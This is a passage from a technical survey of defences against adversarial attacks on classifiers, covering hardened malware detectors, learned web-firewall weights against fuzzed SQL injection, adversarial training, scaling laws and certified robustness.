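Demontis and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps. The original SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% only after fifteen. They describe this as about a tenfold improvement, but the ratio is 7.5. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the original SVM, about 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

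Clean performance fell only slightly. With no attack, the ensemble detected over 96% of the malware, and the original SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker can't remove, did clearly worse on unmodified apps.

Sec-SVM also changed how the attacker had to alter his app. Against the original SVM, he mostly added features that are rare in malware, such as a request for a touchscreen. Adding an unused feature is fairly safe. Sec-SVM gave smaller absolute weights to signs of a harmless app than to signs of malware, so he gained more by removing features. This is riskier, because removing a system call may require him to encrypt the code that makes it, and a mistake can stop the app from running.

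However, the researchers simulated the attack on lists of features and did not build the modified apps. Pierazzi and colleagues later used working apps to evade Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN. Limiting the weights also can't help once the attacker changes a malicious app so much that it has nearly the same features as a harmless one. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the choice of features, and argue that no learning algorithm could then distinguish the two apps.

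"Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!" concedes that Sec-SVM may perform unsatisfactorily against well-informed attackers, and suggests retraining often and collecting more varied data to keep attackers from learning enough about the system. Those measures rely on obscurity, so they would not help against the white-box attacker Sec-SVM was designed for.

### Learning the weights of a web firewall

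In an SQL injection, an attacker targets a website's database by typing fragments of database code into a form, for example to make a login page skip the password check. ModSecurity, an open-source web firewall, looks for such code with a public collection of rules. Each rule that matches a request adds 2 to 5 points, and the firewall blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. The firewall is therefore a linear classifier whose weights experts set by hand.

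Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, used the 62 rules for SQL injection as features and learned the weights from data. They attacked the resulting firewall with WAF-A-MoLE, a fuzzer that rewrites a query without changing what it does, for example by changing upper case to lower case, inserting comments or adding a condition that is always true. It keeps the rewrites that lower the firewall's score and repeats the process, querying the firewall up to 2,000 times. The fuzzer uses only the scores, so this is a black-box attack, and a white-box attacker might do better.

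They tried two defences. The first, SecSVM, is their variant of the Android method, which keeps every weight between $-t$ and $t$ and drops the $\ell_2$ penalty. The second adds 5,000 fuzzed attacks, labelled as malicious, to the training data and retrains the model. The table shows the share of attacks detected when the firewall wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, with all 62 rules available. One data set has artificially generated legitimate queries, and the other has legitimate requests from real traffic.

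| Model | Generated data, original attacks | Generated data, fuzzed attacks | Real traffic, original attacks | Real traffic, fuzzed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| SVM with $\ell_2$ penalty | 86.8% | 63.0% | 99.4% | 70.7% |
| SecSVM | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| SVM with $\ell_2$ penalty, retrained | 85.3% | 81.4% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| SecSVM, retrained | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

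On the real traffic, SecSVM withstood the fuzzer almost completely without having trained on any fuzzed attacks. On the generated data, it did slightly worse than the ordinary SVM, though it did better with smaller sets of rules. Retraining on fuzzed attacks helped on both data sets.

SecSVM's threat model explains part of this. The $\ell_1$ norm represents an attacker who can switch any rule on or off separately, but rewriting a query to avoid one rule may avoid several others or set off new ones. After fuzzing, more than a third of the rules matched less often, some were unaffected, and some matched only the rewritten attacks. Retraining moved weight away from the rules that matched less often and onto the other two groups. A penalty on the largest weight can't shift weight in this way, because it doesn't depend on which rules the fuzzer can avoid.

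How the researchers chose $t$ may also have mattered. They picked the value that worked best on unmodified data, whereas Demontis and colleagues had included simulated attacks when choosing their bounds. Floris and colleagues start from a separate budget for each query but put the norm outside the loss. This would be exact if the loss were linear, but the hinge loss is flat for margins above 1.

The paper's headline claim is that robustness improved by up to 85%. The best retrained model detected 84.9% of fuzzed attacks on the generated data, compared with 45.9% for the best hand-set configuration. That is a gain of 39 percentage points, or 85% in relative terms. The best model was a random forest, a nonlinear combination of decision trees, but the retrained linear models came within about five points of it.

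The researchers used the same fuzzer to generate the training and test attacks, although they ran it afresh against each model. If a retrained model relies on traces that this fuzzer happens to leave, it may do worse against attacks from another tool.

### Penalising the gradient of a nonlinear model

A deep network's gradient differs from input to input. Close to any one input, however, its loss is roughly linear, with the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ playing the part of the weights. Applying the linear result to this approximation gives:

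$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_x \ell(x) \rVert_*$$

The designer can therefore train the network on its ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. Biggio's lecture gives the version for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which penalises the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm.

The technique is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation", according to *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which examined it as a defence against attacks.

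Penalising the gradient directly means differentiating it again, which is expensive. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids this with an estimate. For each training example, the algorithm:

1. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input;
2. scales the gradient to length 1 to get a direction;
3. moves the input a small distance $h$ in that direction and computes the loss again;
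4. divides the change in loss by $h$, which approximates the gradient's length, and squares the result.

It then adds the average of these squares, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary loss and updates the network's parameters. This resembles training on a single-step gradient attack, and *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) interprets a gradient penalty in this way.

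The approximation is accurate only for small changes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) shows that the error shrinks faster than the budget as the budget approaches zero, but this gives little information about the error at a fixed budget. Suppose a model has one feature, and its loss is zero up to $x = 0.1$ and then rises with a slope of 10. At $x = 0$ the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can raise the loss to $10 \times 0.4 = 4$.

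Many networks have sharp bends like this one because they use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that gradient penalties work much better when smooth functions replace ReLU. On ImageNet, their method reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for training on attacks of three gradient steps. It used 60% of the computation that such training needs. Researchers had commonly believed that gradient penalties were far less effective than training on attacks.

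Even with smooth functions, the penalty applies only at the training examples, and *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) notes that such penalties constrain the model only very near them. Training can also make the gradient small at an example while leaving a steep rise nearby. This produces gradient masking, in which an attacker who follows the gradient makes little progress even though adversarial examples still exist.

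For classifiers with two classes, the link is exact and doesn't depend on gradients. If the designer measures loss by counting errors, an example is an error under attack if the model already gets it wrong or if a permitted change can move it across the decision boundary. The worst-case error is therefore the ordinary error plus the share of examples that are classified correctly but lie within reach of the boundary. Minimising this sum discourages long boundaries that run through crowded regions of the data. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that expresses the second term as a "nonlocal" length of the boundary, which depends on points up to a distance $\epsilon$ away.

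Measuring how close each example lies to a deep network's decision boundary is a hard optimisation problem, so designers more often approximate the inner maximisation by taking several gradient steps from each training example. They then train the network on the resulting examples.

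## Adversarial training of deep networks

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs that have been attacked during training, paired with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the version that later work builds on. It starts from the min-max problem of robust optimisation and uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the strongest attack.

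### The training loop

The experiments used two collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horses, dogs and ships. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 later became the usual test.

Training repeats these steps:

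1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If its total change exceeds 8, trim it to 8.
4. Repeat step 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

With $x'_i$ for the attacked version of image $i$, $n$ for the number of images in the batch and $\eta$ for the size of the update, step 5 is:

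$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(x'_i), y_i)$$

The attack always uses the current weights, so the network trains against a white-box attacker. Floris and colleagues instead added a fixed set of fuzzed queries to their firewall's training data.

A network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack. With adversarial training, the same design reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under that attack. Its accuracy under a weaker, seven-step attack was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own weights, and 64.2% when it used a surrogate that the researchers had trained in the same way. On MNIST, a much easier problem, the adversarially trained network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

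Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The boundary between two classes has to avoid a box around each training image, not just the image, so it needs a more complicated shape. Some small networks that learned well from clean images gave every image the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD.

### Why an approximate attack is enough

Because PGD may miss the highest loss, training on its results may not lower the worst-case loss. Suppose first that the attack finds the worst change to an input. If the attacker has only two possible changes, causing losses of 3 and 2, the worst-case loss is 3. A small update to the weights that lowers the loss from the first change lowers the worst-case loss by the same amount. The second change matters only once its loss becomes the larger one.

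Danskin's theorem extends this reasoning to infinitely many possible changes. If a single change produces the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change. The designer can therefore hold the attacked images fixed while updating the weights.

The theorem strictly requires a smooth loss and an exact worst-case attack, and these experiments have neither. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum of the loss is enough, because it is the worst change within a smaller part of the manipulation set, and lowering the loss there still makes progress.

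This would achieve little if much worse changes lay elsewhere in the set. To check, the researchers attacked several test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at very different images, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers, so one attack was about as informative as many.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectured that a network trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) would resist any attack that relies on gradients. The paper's experiment couldn't rule out a rare, much more damaging change to an input that gradient steps seldom reach, but later tests support the conjecture. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists a similar network by the same researchers at 44.04% accuracy under attack, less than two points below the paper's own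 figure.

### Computation and the single-step shortcut

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the extra computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on the batch. An ordinary training step takes about three, one for the predictions and two for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each attack step takes about two. With ten attack steps and the more elaborate TRADES loss, one training step takes 27 forward passes, nine times the usual number.

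By the same count, the seven-step method takes $7 \times 2 + 3 = 17$ forward passes, while a single attack step would reduce this to 5. The single-step attack, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every colour value by the full budget at once. It works well only if the loss is nearly linear across that budget.

Mądry and colleagues compared the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean images | Single-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
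|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On single-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On seven-step PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on single-step attacks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which suggests that the attacks were helping it. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, which are all of a narrow kind, so a network can learn to recognise them and read the label from them. This effect is called label leaking. The network learned nothing that helped against PGD, which fooled it on every test image. Researchers now usually call this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting.

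A designer who tested this network only with the attack used in training would report 95.1% robust accuracy. Adding a small random change before the attack's single step hardly exposes the problem, since the network still scored 95.0%.

Single-step attacks work better with smaller budgets. Researchers have also found methods that need less compute and avoid the collapse at 8/255. *Fast is better than free* (2020) is listed on RobustBench at 43.21% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 2017 network, but its clean accuracy is about four points lower.

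### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can reduce robust accuracy, even with a strong attack. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Designers usually train deep networks for as long as they can, because overfitting tends to do little damage to clean accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it greatly reduces robust accuracy. They saw this on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

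In robust overfitting, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the network gets worse at resisting attacks on new images. The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the designer attacks held-out images at intervals during training and keeps the version of the network that resists these attacks best. Rice and colleagues also tried regularisation and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, but no remedy on its own improved much on early stopping.

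In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that some large networks have almost no loss on attacked training data and still resist attacks on new data. The proof, which requires good data, well-separated classes and a suitable attack budget, shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training will find them. Some gap between robustness on training data and on new data remains in any case.

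One proposed cause of robust overfitting is that the training labels are too certain. An attacked picture of a horse may look partly like a dog, but its label still gives "horse" a probability of 1. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, cite work that makes this link and uses softer labels, which give some probability to other classes.

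### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images, so the designer can't directly set how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two aims by splitting the worst-case error, as in the last section, into clean errors and errors that only an attack causes. They replace each part with a smooth loss because gradient methods can't minimise a count of errors.

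Their method is called TRADES. With several classes, its objective has the following form, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it:

$$\min_w \sum_i \Big[\ell(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{x'_i \in \Phi(x_i)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x'_i)\,\Vert\,p_w(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_w(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an attack.

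The second term doesn't use the correct label. If the network classifies a clean picture of a horse as a dog, that term only trains it to keep the label "dog" under attack, and the first term has to correct the mistake. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. If $\beta$ is very large, the network can reach the lowest loss by giving the same output for every input, which no attack can change.

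Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks, and RobustBench later measured 53.08%. Clean accuracy was 84.92%, about two points below the 2017 network.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

The next gains came from larger networks and especially from more images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested the same network design with and without extra training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues used synthetic images, which a generative model produces to resemble the originals. The table gives scores from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench. In the networks' names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width as a multiple of the standard width.

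| Work | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
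| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Without additional images, the best entries reach only about 58%. The leading model used 6,000 synthetic images for each of the 50,000 real images in the original training set.

MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network, initially appeared to score 75.28%, but another attack reduced this to 73.10%. Progress on the leaderboard then stopped. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best RobustBench model has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

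Recent papers still build on the methods of 2017 and 2019. Gonçalves and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a much smaller network, in the standard way and then added a module that rescales the signals inside it. Accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. The module may therefore have mostly made the network harder for PGD to attack, with only a small increase in robustness.

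### A scaling law for robustness

To find out how far larger networks and more data could take this method, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out over 200 training runs. The networks they used for fitting had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and they trained them on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is:

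$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $L$ is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the data grow. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term, 0.48, is constant.

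The researchers use another fitted formula, roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$, to convert loss $L$ to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Even an infinitely large network with unlimited perfect data would therefore reach only about 90% accuracy. Less realistic images raise the constant in the loss formula. For images from one of their best generators, the constant is 0.56, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy.

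The formula made useful predictions within the range of the experiments. It accurately predicted the loss for two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also indicated that the previous best model was too large for its amount of data. A network less than a third the size, trained on more images with the same total computation, did about one point better.

The plateau is less certain because it lies far beyond anything the researchers trained. An alternative formula they fitted to the same kind of data has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the limit nearer 87%. Both formulas also assume one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could change the result.

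According to the formulas, scale alone is very unlikely to bring models close to the limit. The leading model took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful AI chips of the time.

### Attacked images that fool people

A limit of 90% could mean that the network is bad at the task, or that some attacked images no longer have a clear right answer. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified the attacked versions. The three people also classified the original versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones.

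The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, the attack had made an image of a horse look like a dog.

If people correctly classified every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. This is close to the plateau in the scaling law, but the agreement may be partly luck. The attack targeted this model, and attacking another would have produced different images. Three team members are also a very small sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that even the originals can be hard to recognise.

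Still, the study shows that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images, because it lets the attacker change the right answer. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The weaker attacks used in training can also produce such images, and training on them teaches the network, for example, to label an image that looks like a dog as a horse.

### The cost in clean accuracy

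A designer who adopts adversarial training needs to know how much accuracy the network will lose on ordinary inputs (its clean accuracy). Papers on robust models rarely report how well the same network would have done without adversarial training. Bunzel estimated the difference for 186 models on RobustBench by looking up published results for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The figures below are average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

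| Images and attack budget | Robust models | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

These averages include older models, so they overstate how much clean accuracy a designer loses by using the best current method. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, about six points above the average for all 98 models.

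The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models also depends on which ordinary model is used. Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench measured 94.78% for its own ordinary network of that design. The leading robust model has an accuracy of 93.68%, about one point below RobustBench's figure and almost six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model of any design.

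Comparing similar designs doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training either, because many robust models were trained on extra data that the ordinary ones lacked. If that data would also improve ordinary networks, the true loss of accuracy is larger than it appears in the table.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative every $\epsilon$, which is also the furthest the attacker can move an input. A classifier that switches its prediction at exactly the same points makes no errors on clean inputs. But the attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval, where the label is different, so the classifier's worst-case error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half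 the time, with or without an attack.

The example proves that a trade-off can occur, but it assumes an attacker who can change the correct label. After the attack, the accurate classifier gives the right answer for the stripe where the input now lies, but the test counts that answer as an error. The horse that turned into a dog on CIFAR-10 is a similar case.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the conflict can also come from features that are useful but easy to alter. Suppose one feature gives the right answer 95% of the time and the attacker can't change it, while many weaker features together give the right answer 99% of the time but the attacker can reverse them all. The most accurate classifier relies on the weak features, so it fails under attack. A robust classifier has to ignore them, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

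In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues argue the opposing view, that a classifier of real images can be both accurate and robust. They blame the trade-off on limited data and training methods. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice the attack budget, no attacked horse can be identical to an attacked dog. A classifier that labels every attacked image correctly must then exist, and the difficulty is finding it. They report that common image datasets meet this condition.

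Progress on CIFAR-10 largely supports them. Between 2017 and 2024, the best model's clean accuracy rose by more than six points and its robust accuracy by almost thirty. The early models were far from any unavoidable limit, and additional images improved both kinds of accuracy.

The separation argument is weaker than it looks, though, because it compares only the images in the dataset. Images of a horse and a dog can be far apart, even if a slight change to the horse image would make it look like a dog to people. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would have to label the altered image a horse. Part of the trade-off at 8/255 therefore probably comes from the manipulation set, and neither more data nor better training would remove that part.

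Designers can also choose how to balance accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and RobustBench lists it with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leading model's on clean images and 4 points lower under attack.

### Attacks outside the manipulation set

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes that the network has trained on. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows small changes to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. RobustBench's $\ell_2$ test uses a budget of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to change a single colour value by about 128 on the 255-point scale, 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Conversely, changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, far over the $\ell_2$ budget.

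A network can also learn a defence that suits only one set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues examined their MNIST network, which they had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of these set every pixel below some threshold to zero. This completely removes small changes to dark pixels, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can change a few pixels from black to white, as an $\ell_1$ budget may allow. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) presented attacks of this kind within months.

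The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the $\ell_\infty$ budget went slightly above 0.3. The network seemed to do well against $\ell_2$ attacks even with large budgets, but those tests used PGD, which relies on gradients. The filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient masking may explain why PGD failed.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested how far protection against visible attacks carries over to new ones. The researchers laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs. Six volunteers still recognised more than 93% of the pictures at every pattern strength. The researchers then fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with half of the images overlaid with patterns, and tested them on new patterns. The protection extended to patterns with a different structure but not to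 patterns in different colours.

They also compared 36 existing vision models, using these patterns and five other kinds of attack. The attacks' success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size, and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. The larger models had often trained on more data as well, so the two effects are hard to separate. These were mostly ordinary models facing attackers who didn't use gradients, so the results give little evidence of how the models would do against a white-box attacker.

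Even within the manipulation set, a score of 73.71% means only that AutoAttack failed on that share of the test images. A better attack might fool the network on some of those images.

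## Models with provable guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no manipulation in a stated set changes a given prediction. This includes manipulations from attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they fall within the set. The proof also holds against a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, because the set contains no adversarial example to find.

Linear classifiers have the simplest certificates. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ lowers a linear classifier's margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of its weights, so the prediction can't change while $\epsilon$ is below the margin divided by that norm. This threshold is the certified radius. For the weights $(2, -1)$ and the input $(1, 0)$, the margin is 2 and the dual norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks is 3, so the certified radius is $2/3$.

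Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly with a certificate at a stated radius. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. If the designer can certify 55% of the test images and the best known attack leaves 70% correctly classified, the model's robustness is unknown on the 15% that withstand the attack but have no certificate. For each of these images, either the proof is too conservative or the attack is too weak.

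A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input can have a certificate for its wrong answer. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier is easy to certify but may have tiny certified radii.

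For ReLU networks, deciding exactly whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with network size. Designers therefore either use conservative proof methods, which sometimes fail to certify safe inputs, or build the model so that the proof is easy.

### Malware scores that can only rise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, designed a classifier for attackers who can add content to a program but can't safely remove any. Their classifier is monotone, which means that raising a feature can never lower the malware score $f$:

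$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

Here $x \le x'$ means that no feature is smaller in $x'$ than in $x$. If the classifier detects a program, it also detects every version an attacker can make by adding features.

A made-up detector flags any program that scores above 2. It gives +3 to programs that set themselves to start with Windows, +2 to those that record keystrokes, and −4 to those that import a printing library. A spying program with the first two features scores 5. If its author imports the printing library without using it, the score drops to 1. A monotone linear detector can't have negative weights, so it might give the printing library a weight of 0, and the score would stay at 5.

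The example also shows how monotonicity can make a detector less accurate. Suppose a harmless tool for disabled users starts with Windows, records keystrokes and prints. The first detector gives it a score of 1 and lets it through, but the monotone one gives it a 5 and raises a false alarm. To avoid such alarms, the designer has to raise the threshold, and the detector then misses more malware.

Incer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters. For each feature of an earlier detector, they considered whether the attacker could easily raise or lower its value. An attacker can easily strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program but can't forge it, so they set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. They merged the features for different packers, tools that hide a program's contents, because an attacker can easily switch between packers.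 They dropped features that the attacker could change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained.

The data came from VirusTotal and covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, the researchers trained on scans from before the date and tested on the next 40,000. With false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of the malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. The researchers call this gap of about 13 points the cost of security. Part of the gap comes from discarding features, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the monotone constraint.

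Combining the two classifiers, so that a program is flagged if either one flags it, recovered most of the loss. One such combination detected 73% of the malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the permitted changes can't hide those programs. The attacker may still be able to hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary classifier caught.

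The guarantee applies only to malware that the classifier already detects. Trained on scans from before February 2014, the monotone classifier caught 57% of the malware in the scans that followed, but only 33% in those from June. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell by a similar amount.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one if the designer processes the features suitably. In principle, then, designers can restrict the search to monotone classifiers without excluding any robust classifier, and the difficulty is finding the right features. According to the paper, histograms are usually unsuitable. For example, when an attacker adds bytes of one value to a file, the shares of all the other values fall.

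Monotonicity is also useful for detectors that monitor a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to execution logs, where each new line can raise the score but never lower it. The detector can therefore stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, claim to have removed the loss in detection performance. Their system, MalSets, turns each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers, keeps only the largest value in each position, and uses a monotone classifier to compute the score from those values. If two suspicious features become $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, the largest values are $(3, 2)$. When the attacker adds a harmless feature with the values $(-5, -5)$, the result stays the same, whereas adding the lists up would have given $(-1, -3)$.

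Only this last stage has to be monotone. The stage that turns features into numbers can be any neural network, so MalSets is less constrained than the 2018 classifier. It also processes features as text and can handle ones that first appear after training. In the dataset the researchers used, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not occurred in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues report that none of five kinds of attack evaded MalSets, and that it matched the best detectors on unmodified apps. The first result follows from the design, since the attacks only added features. The second is more interesting, because robustness had often greatly reduced the accuracy of earlier monotone detectors.

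### Limiting how fast the scores change

An attacker who changes an image can make any pixel lighter or darker, so there is no safe direction for a monotone classifier to rely on. The designer can instead limit how fast the network's scores change as the input moves. Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which, for every pair of inputs:

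$$\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_2$$

The certified radius follows from this limit and the margin $M$, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. An attack $\delta$ can move the list of scores by a distance of at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. It closes the gap fastest by lowering the highest score and raising the other one by the same amount, $a$. The list then moves by $\sqrt{a^2 + a^2} = \sqrt{2}\,a$ while the gap shrinks by $2a$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance moved. The prediction therefore can't change as long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < M$, and the certified radius is:

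$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.3 and $L = 1$, then $R = 0.7/1.41 \approx 0.5$. The certificate takes almost no extra time because it needs only the scores that the network has already computed.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless $L$ is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero about 0.07 away from the image. A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

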